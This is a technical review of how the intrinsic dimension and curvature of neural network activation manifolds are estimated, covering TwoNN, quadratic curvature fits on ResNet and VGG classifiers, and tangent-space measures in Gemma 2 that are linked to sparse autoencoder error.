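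Image classifiers are likely to produce something like this, since their training pushes different categories apart. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, also cite evidence that the images themselves lie on a separate manifold for each category. A random sample of 2,000 images from about 1,000 categories has only about two per category, so the estimate for the last hidden layer probably reflects the arrangement of the categories more than the shape of any one of them. Ansuini and colleagues also computed the PC-ID within single categories, which removes the clusters formed by categories but not smaller ones formed by, say, pose or background.

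Flat pieces that cross each other also produce a large gap between local and global dimension. Eleven 18-dimensional pieces that meet at right angles at a common centre span 198 directions, and if they contribute equally the PC-ID is 179. This matters for interpretability because sparse autoencoders represent activations as sums of a few dictionary directions, and such sums lie on crossing flat pieces. We would therefore expect a large gap even if the activations had no curved features. The normal-distribution control can't distinguish the two cases, because a single round cloud differs from crossing pieces as much as it differs from a curved sheet.

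### What TwoNN measures in high dimensions

TwoNN estimates are close to the true ID up to about 20. Above that they are too low, and Ansuini and colleagues treat them as lower bounds. Underestimating the ID exaggerates the gap, so the gap in the middle layers, where the estimates exceed 100, is less trustworthy than the gap in the last hidden layer.

The underlying problem is that even the nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. Among 2,000 points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about 2000^(−1/d) away, where d is the dimension. This distance is 0.02 in two dimensions, 0.66 in 18 and 0.96 in 200. Even in 18 dimensions, an estimate that uses only two neighbours covers a region almost as wide as the data, and the assumption of constant density is hard to defend over that distance.

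Schulte and Rügamer object more generally that TwoNN estimates rise in the early layers of nearly every network, even within single image categories, although the true ID can't rise from one layer to the next. A layer normally has a limit on how much it can stretch distances, and no map with such a limit can increase the true dimension of a set. In three language models, the researchers traced the rise to distances that grew by similar amounts. For example, adding 10 to distances of 1 and 2 lowers their ratio from 2 to 1.09, which makes the TwoNN estimate much higher.

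They infer that the estimates do not track the ID, even in relative terms. This seems right for the strict mathematical ID, which describes infinitely small neighbourhoods. Facco and colleagues had a more practical quantity in mind, the number of directions with appreciable variation at a chosen scale. A layer can raise that number by amplifying variation that was previously too faint to matter. Ansuini and colleagues demonstrated the reverse effect by adding a random amount of brightness to each picture of a handwritten digit. This added a direction of variation, but because the new direction dwarfed the others, the estimated ID dropped from about 13 to 3. (The PC-ID must have dropped to about 1, which would make the gap negative.)

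The scale at which TwoNN measures ID depends on the number of points. Facco and colleagues tested it on a plane with a little noise added in 20 other directions. They obtained an ID of 2 with around 1,000 points, but higher values with more points, because the neighbours were then close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. They recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsets and looking for a range where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours. The extended version, Gride, is less sensitive to noise and can estimate the ID at different scales without discarding data.

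### Larger gaps in wider language models

Language models have even larger gaps. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured both dimensions in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used the last token's activation for sets of 10,000 short texts. The intrinsic dimension was around 10 and the linear dimension around 1,000, although they set the variance threshold at 99% instead of 90%. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports low intrinsic dimensions, with peaks of 19 to 22 in six models, and *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38.

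Lee and colleagues also found that the linear dimension grew in proportion to the width of the model, while the ID hardly changed, so wider models have larger gaps. A larger gap does not necessarily mean that the manifold bends more, because a 99% threshold counts many directions with little variance, and a wider layer has room for more of them.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so texts of limited length can produce only finitely many activations, and Schulte and Rügamer point out that the ID of a finite set is strictly zero. Any positive ID estimate for a language model therefore describes how separate points are arranged at some scale. They also found that ID estimates rise and fall across the layers of language models with the entropy of the principal-component variances, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over straight directions. ID and PC-ID may therefore not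 be independent measurements. The VGG-16 results suggest that they are not equivalent either, because training greatly changed the ID profile but left the PC-ID profile similar to that of a network with random weights.

### Why the size of the gap is not an amount of curvature

The gap can't be converted into a curvature, even on a noise-free manifold. For points spread evenly along half a circle, the first principal component captures 84% of the variance, so the PC-ID is 2 and there is a gap. For a quarter of the same circle, it captures 96% and the gap disappears, although both arcs have the same constant curvature.

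The opposite can also happen. Take the closed curve with the 200 coordinates

cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 100t, sin 100t

All the coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the PC-ID is 180, while the ID is 1. Yet the curve bends quite gently. Its radius of curvature is about 7.5 and every point is 10 units from the mean, so its curvature times this distance is 1.34, compared with 1 for a circle. The gap is large because the curve is long and keeps turning into new directions.

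The gap also doesn't show where the manifold curves, because both counts summarise the whole set of activations. A single sharp fold and a slight bend everywhere can give the same two numbers. Very tight folds may shrink the gap. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) notes that a manifold with a small reach can look as if it fills more of the space than it does, which tends to raise the estimated ID.

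The choice of variance threshold can affect the linear dimension more than the manifold does. If the variances of the principal components fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., a 90% threshold gives a linear dimension of 6 and a 99% threshold gives about 60. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) reports a 99% count alongside the effective dimension, which would be 2.5 for these variances. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports counts at 50%, 70% and 90%, which is sensible when there is no natural cut-off. Kaufman and Azencot, who later tested the gap against fitted curvature in ResNet18, caution that dimension estimates need not reveal curvature.

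### Distances along the manifold and deep belief networks

A related method divides the distance between two activations along the manifold, called the geodesic distance, by the straight-line distance between them. This ratio is 1 on a straight line and π/2, or about 1.57, for opposite points on a circle. For points a distance s apart along a gentle curve with curvature κ, it is about 1 + κ²s²/24, so it depends on the amount of bending, unlike the gap between local and global dimension. The ratio is close to 1 for all nearby pairs, so only distant pairs are informative.

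The geodesic distance has to be estimated from the sample. Isomap, a method for flattening curved data, joins each point to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours and adds up the lengths of the links along the shortest route between two points. Grant and colleagues describe its use on recordings of brain activity before a monkey reached for a target. The PCA variances declined gradually, but Isomap gave two dominant dimensions. The difference between geodesic and straight-line distance was also larger for more distant pairs, as expected on a curved surface.

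*Why Deep Learning Works* (Brahma, Wu and She, 2016) compared these distances in deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time without labels, and concluded that successive layers flatten the data. Ansuini and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their conclusion and note that the earlier study used a small network and simple data. The two findings may be compatible. For example, unrolling a tight flat spiral into half a circle greatly lowers the distance ratio but leaves the ID at 1 and the PC-ID at 2.

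A more serious worry is a shortcut in the network of links, because one wrong link can make a whole manifold look flatter. Consider a hairpin curve with two straight sides, each 5 long and 0.2 apart. The route along the curve from one open end to the other is about 10, so the ratio for the two ends is about 50. If the sampled points on each side are 0.25 apart, the nearest neighbour of one end is the other end, so Isomap links them directly and their ratio becomes 1. The link also turns the hairpin into a loop, which cuts the longest route between any two points from about 10 to about 5.

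A layer that presses the folds of a manifold closer together would create more shortcuts between them, and the ratio would fall with depth even though the folds remained. Using fewer neighbours removes some of the wrong links, but with too few the network breaks into pieces and some distances become undefined. Sparse data make both problems worse, and Gashler, Ventura and Martinez report that Isomap has difficulty with poorly sampled areas. The ratio can also be too high, because routes through scattered points zigzag, and on a flat sheet with a hole they have to go around it. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the manifold bends.

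## Quadratic surfaces fitted to ResNet and VGG activations

Dimension counts and distance ratios describe a whole set of activations. One can measure how sharply the manifold bends at a single activation by fitting a curved surface to the points around it and calculating the surface's second derivatives. Kaufman and Azencot did this for ResNet and VGG image classifiers, using a regression method that Yangyang Li had published as curvature-aware manifold learning.

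### Fitting the surface

The method needs an estimate of the intrinsic dimension d, which comes from TwoNN. It then repeats these steps for each activation z:

1. Collect a number of nearby activations and subtract z from each.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to the differences. Like PCA, this gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along them. The first d serve as the tangent space and the other D − d as the normal directions.
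3. Describe each neighbour by its d tangent coordinates u and its D − d heights, one for each normal direction.
4. For each normal direction, use least squares to find the slopes b and the symmetric matrix H that best fit

   height ≈ b·u + ½ uᵀHu

5. Compute the d eigenvalues of H, which is called the Hessian.
6. Average the absolute values of all d(D − d) eigenvalues.

The average over all activations is the layer's mean absolute principal curvature (MAPC). The simplest case is a curve in a plane. Suppose the neighbours at u = −1 and u = 1 have heights of 0.03 and 0.07. The fit gives a slope of 0.02 and a second derivative of 0.1.

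The slopes allow for a slightly tilted tangent space, and the method discards them after the fit. The eigenvalues of H are exactly the principal curvatures only where the slopes are zero. On a curve with slope m, the second derivative is (1 + m²)^(3/2) times the curvature, so at a slope of 0.3 it overestimates the curvature by about 14%.

Each regression has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, which is 65 for d = 10 and 230 for d = 20. Kaufman and Azencot (2025) point out in *Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* that the number of neighbours therefore has to grow with the square of d. With fewer neighbours than unknowns, infinitely many quadratic surfaces fit equally well.

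Kaufman and Azencot checked the original procedure on spheres and ellipsoids, whose curvatures are known. Such a check is useful because the factor ½ is easy to omit. The appendix to *Analyzing Deep Transformer Models for Time Series Forecasting via Manifold Learning* (Kaufman and Azencot, 2024) lists the squared coordinates without the ½ and equates their coefficients with the entries of H. Taken literally, this would halve the diagonal entries but not the others, and a sphere of radius 1 would have a measured curvature of ½. The check doesn't test the choice of neighbours, which is the hard part with images, because an analyst can sample a sphere as densely as necessary.

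### Near-copies in place of neighbours

In *Curvature-based Comparison of Two Neural Networks*, Yu, Long and Hopcroft (2018) had already found that AlexNet's activations for different ImageNet pictures were much too far apart for a local fit. The average distances in its three fully connected layers were about 320, 100 and 90. They therefore made artificial neighbours for each picture by computing the singular value decomposition of each of its three colour channels and setting the smallest 1 to 22 singular values to zero. This gave 22³ = 10,648 near-copies of every picture, whose activations were less than 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 apart in the three layers.

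Kaufman and Azencot made near-copies of an image by keeping or zeroing each of its ten smallest singular values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, including the original. They passed all of them through the network and used the activations in each layer as the neighbourhood.

This solves the problem of sparse data, but it changes what the method measures. Zeroing a small singular value only removes one faint pattern from the image, so the 1,024 images made from a photograph of a cat don't include natural neighbours such as the same cat with its head turned or in softer light. The method therefore measures how the network bends a small ten-dimensional patch of pixel space, which may not lie along the manifold of natural images.

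There is also a mismatch between d, which TwoNN estimates from the differences between real pictures, and the near-copies, which vary in only ten directions. If d is greater than ten in some hidden layer, the near-copies can't span the tangent space. The decomposition then fills the remaining dimensions with directions produced by the bending, and the heights no longer include that bending.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Local Dimension of Deep Manifold*, found that the choice of artificial neighbours affects even the local dimension. They made neighbours by slightly cropping or rotating ImageNet pictures or adding a little random pixel noise, and preferred noise because it can move a picture in any direction. They found variation in all 1,000 directions in the last layer of VGG19, whereas Yu and colleagues had found about 8 in the last layer of AlexNet. The two groups also used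 different counting rules, with Yu and colleagues counting the components needed for 90% of the variance and Zhang and colleagues looking for a sudden drop in the singular values.

At the input, the 1,024 near-copies are the corners of a flat box. The box has zero curvature whatever the shape of the manifold of natural images, so a very low MAPC at the input results from how the near-copies are constructed. MAPC is then almost guaranteed to rise somewhat in the first layers, because a nonlinear network will normally bend a flat box.

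Using only the corners also hides part of the bending. Suppose a pattern of strength t produces a height of ½ct² in some layer. The near-copies contain only t = 0 and t = 1, and a straight line fits those two heights perfectly. If a layer bent the box along each of the ten patterns separately, all 1,024 activations would still lie on a flat piece. The fit can detect only interactions, where the response to two patterns together differs from the sum of the separate responses. In their work on forecasting, Kaufman and Azencot multiplied the smallest singular values by random numbers between 0 and 1, which puts points inside the box and allows the fit to detect bending along individual patterns too.

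The fitted curvature also depends on the size of the box. ResNet and VGG networks are piecewise linear, because their basic nonlinear operation replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They therefore map a flat box to flat facets joined at creases. The curvature is zero on every facet and undefined at the creases, so the quadratic fit smooths over the creases. If the slope changes from −m to m at a crease, the best-fitting parabola over the stretch from −s to s has a curvature of 2.5m/s. Halving the size of the box doubles the fitted curvature, provided that the crease stays inside it.

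### The curvature profile of trained classifiers

Kaufman and Azencot applied the method to six architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 categories. MAPC rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. It increased steeply in the early layers, stayed level for most of the network, and increased sharply again in the last layer. Untrained networks did not have this profile. The final increase was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and only mild on ImageNet.

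More accurate networks had a larger normalised difference in MAPC between the last two layers, and this difference also grew with accuracy during training. Networks trained with mixup had flatter representations than those trained with other methods. Mixup trains a network on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportions, which encourages its output to change linearly between them. This should lower a measure of nonlinearity, so the result counts in favour of MAPC.

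### How the number of coordinates changes MAPC

Adding coordinates that are always zero does not change a surface's shape, but it lowers its MAPC. Let S be the sum of the absolute principal curvatures at a point over all normal directions. The mean at that point is

S / (d(D − d))

Adding m zero coordinates to every point leaves S the same but changes the denominator to d(D + m − d). A sphere of radius 1 has a MAPC of 1 in three-dimensional space. In ten-dimensional space it has eight normal directions, seven of which contribute only zeros, so its MAPC is 1/8. In 512 dimensions it is 1/510.

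This matters because the layers of a classifier differ in width. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 numbers, the last hidden layer of ResNet18 has 512, and the output has one per category. With d = 5, the same amount of bending in the same few directions gives a MAPC 613 times higher at the CIFAR-10 output than at the input. The reported rise is about 19,000-fold, so the change in width could account for around two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. But the overall ratio has little meaning because the starting value is close to zero by construction, so the jump in the last layer is a better test.

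The effect of width is weaker if the bending is spread over many normal directions. If the total bending (the square root of the sum of squares) is fixed, the mean absolute value is proportional to 1/(D − d) when all the bending is in one direction and to 1/√(D − d) when it is spread equally over all of them. The table shows how much MAPC would change in these two cases between a layer with 512 coordinates and the output, if d = 5 and the bending stayed the same. It includes the forecasting transformers from Kaufman and Azencot's 2024 paper, which have 512 coordinates in their hidden layers and one output per forecast variable.

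| Data | Output coordinates | Change in MAPC from width alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 (power transformers) | 7 | × 16 to 254 | Main rise often at the output |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | × 10 to 101 | Sharp rise at the output |
| Weather | 21 | × 5.6 to 32 | Main rise often at the output |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | × 2.3 to 5.3 | Smaller rise at the output |
| Electricity use | 321 | × 1.3 to 1.6 | Main rise earlier, at the start of the decoder |
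| Road traffic | 862 | × 0.6 to 0.8 | Main rise earlier, at the start of the decoder |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | × 0.5 to 0.7 | Mild rise at the output |

The match is good. The sharpest jumps at the output occur where the output has few coordinates. The mild rise on ImageNet also fits for the wider ResNets, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 coordinates, because the factor for them is between 1.4 and 2.1. Kaufman and Azencot suggest that the weather and ETTm1 data behave alike because climate affects the temperature of power transformers, but the small number of output variables seems a simpler explanation.

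Width can't fully explain these changes in MAPC, though. If it did, untrained networks would also show a jump in the last layer, since they have the same widths as trained ones. The rise at the start of the decoder also occurs between layers of equal width. Across architectures, a wider last hidden layer lowers MAPC in that layer and enlarges the final jump. Wider networks are also often more accurate, so width could produce some of the correlation with accuracy. But the jump also grew during training, while width stayed constant. Training therefore changes the geometry or scale of the activations, and comparisons within one layer of one architecture are more trustworthy than comparisons between layers.

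Another defect of MAPC is that it depends on the choice of normal axes. For example, a curve with a curvature of 1 in three-dimensional space has two normal directions. If one axis points along the bend, the two values are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. If both axes are at 45 degrees to the bend, both values are 0.71, so the mean is also 0.71. The square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues would avoid this problem, because rotating the normal axes or adding zero coordinates leaves it unchanged.

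### Rescaling and the jump in the last layer

MAPC also rises when the activations shrink, and they can shrink a lot from one layer to the next. In one of the AlexNets that Yu and colleagues studied, the average length of an activation was 270, 94 and 103 in the three fully connected layers. A uniform shrinking from 270 to 94 would multiply every principal curvature by 2.9.

Uneven stretching has a stronger effect. Suppose a faint pattern of strength t moves the activation a distance a·t along the manifold and ½b·t² in a normal direction. The tangent coordinate is u = a·t, so the height is ½(b/a²)u² and the curvature is b/a². Halving the coefficient a quadruples the curvature, even though the nonlinear part of the response, b, stays the same.

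This is relevant to the final jump because the last layer of a ResNet or VGG classifier is a linear map. It can't add nonlinearity, so it can raise MAPC only by changing lengths, angles or the number of coordinates. The same point also suggests another reason for the link with accuracy. A good classifier should ignore faint patterns, so a should be small at the output. The ratio b/a² can then be large even when the whole response is too weak to affect any decision. Kaufman and Azencot instead interpret the high final curvature as something classifiers need in order to handle widely varying inputs. Measuring a and b separately would help decide between these explanations.

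### Other uses of the quadratic fit

Yu and colleagues combined the fitted Hessians into the Riemann tensor, which describes intrinsic curvature. Each entry is a sum of products over the normal directions, not a mean, so zero coordinates don't affect it. They compared two AlexNets trained from different starting weights. For each goldfish picture, they sorted the curvature values in both networks and divided one list by the other. The typical ratio was between 0.8 and 1.2 for 66%, 56% and 42% of the pictures in the three layers. For sectional curvature, the Gaussian curvature of a two-dimensional slice, the shares were only 30%, 26% and 14%.

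Some of the curvatures in that comparison were as high as 1,000. A sphere with that Gaussian curvature has a radius of 0.03, far below the upper limits of 0.3 to 0.9 on the distances within a neighbourhood. The quadratic formula could not hold across the neighbourhoods unless they were much smaller than these limits. The largest values may come from tangent directions in which the points barely vary, because an error of ε in the height at a distance s changes the estimated curvature by 2ε/s², which grows rapidly as s shrinks.

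Kaufman and Azencot found that in forecasting, a lower final MAPC went with a lower error, the opposite of the relation in classifiers. The correlations averaged about 0.7. They attribute the reversal to a difference between classification and regression. But each correlation comes from only four points, one for each forecasting horizon from 96 to 720 time steps. Errors normally grow with the horizon, and if curvature does too, the two will correlate even if curvature doesn't predict which of two models forecasts better.

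Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Bias Formation in Deep Neural Networks*, used real activations as neighbours and treated each image category as a separate manifold. On four image collections, categories with higher curvature had lower accuracy. Their fit used only one normal direction, the one with the smallest non-zero variance in the neighbourhood. This is an odd choice because bending adds variance, so the manifold probably bends very little in that direction. They then multiplied the eigenvalues together instead of averaging them. With ten tangent directions, doubling the size of the activations would divide this product by 1,024, so a modest difference in spread between two categories could outweigh a difference in shape.

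A more practical way to test fitted surfaces is to use points on them as training data. Kaufman and Azencot fitted quadratic surfaces to the training examples of regression tasks and added random points from the surfaces to the training set. In predicting aerofoil noise, the added points reduced the error from 2.901 to 1.455, but their earlier method, which uses the tangent space without curvature, had already reached 1.471. On air pollution, the error was 0.507 with the quadratic surfaces and 0.512 with the earlier method, and on exchange rates the earlier method was slightly better. The quadratic terms therefore added little, either because these data are nearly flat at the scale of a neighbourhood or because there were too few neighbours to estimate the curvature.

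In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) say that the results of geometric studies like these depend strongly on the dataset, the architecture and the estimator. They provide image collections for calibrating estimators. One contains 64-by-64-pixel pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in position, size and rotation on a dense grid, so every picture has close neighbours on the real manifold. They calculate the curvature from differences between adjacent pictures. Comparing fits to these neighbours with fits to singular-value near-copies of the same pictures would show how far the near-copies misrepresent the manifold, which a test on a sphere cannot show.

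## Tangent-space rotation and local flatness in Gemma 2

With 20 tangent directions, a quadratic fit needs at least 230 neighbours for every activation. Estimating only the tangent space needs far fewer. If the manifold is curved, the tangent spaces of nearby activations differ, and activations lie further from a tangent space as the neighbourhood grows. Zaher and colleagues measured both effects in every layer of two Gemma 2 language models, and tested whether they predict how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations.

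### Principal angles and tangent variation

Two d-dimensional spaces have d angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of a matrix Uᵢ are d perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangent space at activation i, and Uⱼ is defined in the same way for activation j, then the singular values of UᵢᵀUⱼ are the cosines of the principal angles.

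*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages these cosines to measure how far the subspaces that a Llama model uses for different variables overlap, and compares the result with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. Zaher and colleagues square the cosines first. The sum of the squares equals the squared Frobenius norm of UᵢᵀUⱼ, which is the sum of its squared entries, so their tangent variation is

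1 − ‖UᵢᵀUⱼ‖² / d = (sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + … ) / d

with one term for each of the d angles. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space that cross at 30 degrees share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. The tangent variation is (0 + 0.25)/2, or 0.125.

For close points, this quantity depends on curvature times distance. On the surface z = ½(κ₁x² + κ₂y²), moving a short distance s along the x axis gives the surface a slope of κ₁s in that direction and none in the other. The principal angles are about κ₁s and 0, and the tangent variation is about κ₁²s²/2. In d dimensions, the average over all directions of movement is

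s² / d² × (the sum of the squared entries of all the Hessians)

Adding zero coordinates or rotating the normal axes leaves this sum unchanged, so tangent variation avoids two of MAPC's defects. Lee and Park derive the same sum as a measure of extrinsic curvature from the rate at which the tangent space rotates. *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach* (Lieutier and Wintraecken, 2024) proves a related result for the largest principal angle between the tangent spaces at two points. If this angle is divided by the distance between the points along the manifold, the largest ratio over all pairs of points equals the manifold's maximum extrinsic curvature.

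Two properties of tangent variation complicate comparisons between layers. Like the turning angle, it depends on the spacing of the points, and it grows with the square of the distance between them. It also averages over all d angles between the tangent spaces, most of which may be zero. On a 20-dimensional sphere in 21-dimensional space, only one of the 20 angles between two tangent spaces is nonzero, so the tangent variation cannot exceed 0.05.

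### The local PCA residual

The second estimator uses how far the neighbours lie from the tangent space. For an activation h and its K nearest neighbours, Zaher and colleagues calculate the covariance of the differences between the neighbours and h. The residual is the share of the total variance outside the leading d directions. They subtract the residual at 30 neighbours from the residual at 200, replace negative results with zero, and average over the layer.

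If the neighbours lie on a curve, spread evenly up to a distance r on either side of h, their average squared distance along the tangent is r²/3. Their heights above the tangent are ½κu² at distance u, so the average squared height is κ²r⁴/20. The residual is about the ratio of the second average to the first, 0.15κ²r², which is zero for a straight line and otherwise grows with r. Álvarez-Vizoso, Kirby and Peterson (2018), in *Integral Invariants from Covariance Analysis of Embedded Riemannian Manifolds*, prove a general version, in which the eigenvalues of a small neighbourhood's covariance contain the curvature in their leading terms.

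In high dimensions, however, 200 neighbours don't reach much further than 30. On an evenly filled d-dimensional sheet, the radius grows by a factor of (200/30)^(1/d), which is 2.6 for d = 2 but only 1.10 for d = 20. The intrinsic dimension was roughly 15 to 26 in the six Gemma layers that Zaher and colleagues examined most closely, so the radius would grow by 8 to 13%. A curved 20-dimensional sheet with a residual of 0.10 at 30 neighbours would have about 0.12 at 200. Even a small bias that depends on the number of neighbours could hide that difference of 0.02.

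### Curvature across the layers

Zaher and colleagues took 50,000 activations from each layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), using tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They set the tangent dimension d for each layer to the median of TwoNN estimates at individual activations. To measure tangent variation, they ran PCA on each activation's 50 nearest neighbours to get its tangent space, then compared that space with those of its five nearest neighbours. They also measured heterogeneity, which is how much the local dimension estimates vary within a neighbourhood of 50. All these estimates use straight-line distance, although they motivate their work with the Fisher–Rao pullback metric, which measures distances by changes in the model's predictions.

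Both curvature estimates rose through the early layers and then stayed roughly level, while intrinsic dimension and heterogeneity peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The two curvature estimates had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. This is weaker confirmation than two independent estimators would give, because both are proportional to squared curvature times squared distance on a smooth sheet, and both use the same neighbours and the same d. A layer where neighbours are further apart, relative to the manifold's radius of curvature, will score higher on both.

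*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* applies the same two ideas to six smaller models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families and reports a different pattern. The local PCA residual was around 0.00001 in every layer, which the paper takes as evidence that the manifold is locally almost flat. The paper uses the residual itself instead of comparing two neighbourhood sizes, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma 2. A tiny residual also doesn't necessarily mean the manifold is flat. The differences between h and its K neighbours span at most K dimensions, so if PCA keeps nearly K components, the residual will be tiny even if the manifold bends.

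### Predicting the error of sparse autoencoders

The width n of a sparse autoencoder is the number of directions in its dictionary, of which it uses only a few to reconstruct each activation. Reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction divided by the activation's squared length, tends to fall as a power of the width:

error ∝ n^(−α)

Gao and colleagues had found α = 0.181 at one layer of GPT-4, which means doubling an autoencoder's width cuts the error by about 12%. Zaher and colleagues estimated α at every layer of the two Gemma models, using 844 publicly released autoencoders and adjusting the errors to 50 active directions per activation. Most layers had only two widths, about 16,000 and either 65,000 (2B) or 128,000 (9B), so α there is the slope between two points.

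Layers with higher measured curvature had a lower α, so a wider dictionary helped them less. The table gives R², the share of the variation in α between layers that each predictor explains. For the held-out figures, the researchers divided the layers into four contiguous blocks and predicted α in each block from the others, leaving out the layers right next to it. A negative value means the prediction was less accurate than using the average α for every layer.

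| Predictor | 2B, all layers | 2B, held out | 9B, all layers | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Tangent variation | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Local PCA residual contrast | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and residual contrast | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

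The residual contrast was the best single predictor of α overall. A formula fitted to it in the 2B model predicted α in the 9B model with an R² of 0.92, and a formula fitted in the 9B model predicted α in the 2B model with an R² of 0.97. This suggests that the relationship holds across model sizes, at least within the Gemma 2 family.

But the number of layers overstates the evidence. Values of α in adjacent layers had a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model, so 42 layers contain far fewer than 42 independent observations. Depth is also a fairly weak baseline, since polynomials often predict poorly outside the range they were fitted to. When Zaher and colleagues first removed a flexible smooth function of depth from α, the geometry could not predict what remained. They point out that the remainder was at most 1.5% of the variation and mostly uncertainty in the slopes.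 This is fair, but it means the result comes from the match between two smooth profiles. To test that match, they shifted the profile of α along the layers and recomputed the fit at every offset. The true alignment fitted best in both models (p = 0.038 and 0.024, the lowest values possible with this test).

Curvature may affect α indirectly. Because a few directions span only a flat space, some error could remain on a curved manifold however wide the dictionary is. If the error approaches such a floor, a slope between two widths underestimates how fast the rest of the error falls. Three layers of each model had enough widths to estimate the floor separately. In the 2B model, the slope fitted without a floor fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose, but the slope fitted with a floor stayed between 0.38 and 0.40. In both models, layers with higher curvature also had higher floors. Three layers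 would fall in this predicted order by chance one time in six, so this is weak support even with two models.

### The 150 synthetic manifolds

Intrinsic dimension and curvature rise together in much of Gemma 2, so Zaher and colleagues also generated manifolds where they could set the two independently. Each started as a flat d-dimensional sheet in 128-dimensional space, with d between 4 and 16. They bent it by adding 256 cosine waves with random directions, frequencies and phases, multiplied by an amplitude a between about 0.3 and 5. Every twelfth manifold instead had an amplitude of zero, which gave 13 exactly flat controls. They then trained autoencoders on every manifold, using 32 active directions and five widths from 256 to 4,096.

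The main analysis covered the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions. If a manifold has six or fewer dimensions, 32 directions are enough to span both its tangent space and all the directions in which it bends to second order, so curvature need not leave an error.

| Outcome | R², dimension alone | R², amplitude alone | R², both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
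| Error at the largest width | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The remaining error was below 0.00002 on the flat controls and between 0.0006 and 0.004 on the least curved manifolds. This is good evidence that curvature makes a manifold harder for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, and that dimension mostly affects how quickly reconstruction improves.

The regressions use the amplitude that the researchers set, so they are not evidence that the curvature estimators work. The researchers do not report running either estimator on these manifolds. Doing so would have been an easy and valuable test, since the true curvature can be calculated from the formula and the flat controls should score zero.

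The amplitude is not quite the curvature either. A larger wave also stretches the sheet along itself, which spreads the bend over a longer distance. Averaging over the random waves, the squared stretch in any tangent direction is about 1 + a²/2, and the size of the second derivative is about 1.2a. The curvature is their ratio,

κ ≈ 1.2a / (1 + a²/2)

which peaks at a = 1.4 and then falls. The manifold as a whole grows too, so the fairer comparison is curvature times the typical distance from the mean. For d = 10, this rough calculation gives 0.7 at the smallest amplitude, 1.9 at a = 2 and 1.8 at a = 5. For the third of the manifolds with amplitudes above 2, a larger amplitude therefore means a larger share of variance outside the original flat sheet, but not more curvature.

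### Rotation on a flat sheet

Noise tilts each estimated tangent space, and two independent tilts look like rotation. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, show that small neighbourhoods within the noise give randomly oriented tangent planes, while large ones give planes that curvature has pushed out of line. They model a neighbourhood as K points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball of radius r, plus noise in every coordinate. If the noise displaces a point by a total distance of ν, a first-order calculation in this model gives each estimated direction a squared tilt of about

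(d + 2)ν² / (Kr²)

in radians. With d = 20, K = 50 and noise a quarter as long as the radius, the tilt is about 9.5 degrees. Two neighbourhoods with separate points would then have a tangent variation of about 0.05 on a perfectly flat sheet, which is already the maximum for a 20-dimensional sphere without noise. A manifold that bends into many normal directions can score higher, but the noise is clearly not negligible. It also contributes more when d is larger, so a layer with a higher intrinsic dimension can appear more curved. *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) derives how noise changes the distribution of this kind of estimate and calls such measurements "highly unreliable" in high dimensions.

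An error in the tangent dimension d can have a larger effect. If the sheet has 10 dimensions but the analyst uses 15, PCA fills the last five with noise directions. If these are unrelated at neighbouring activations, the tangent variation is 5/15, or 0.33, even if the sheet is flat. Such an overestimate could easily occur, because *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) finds that TwoNN, which sets d here, substantially overestimates the local dimension of noisy data.

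The measurement may also miss some rotation, because neighbouring activations share many of their own neighbours. In an isolated cluster of 51 activations, the neighbours of each activation are the other 50, so PCA runs on almost the same points every time and finds almost the same tangent space, however curved the cluster is. Repeated uses of a common word might form such clusters in early layers. If later layers separate these activations as context accumulates, the measured tangent variation would rise even if the shape of the manifold did not change.

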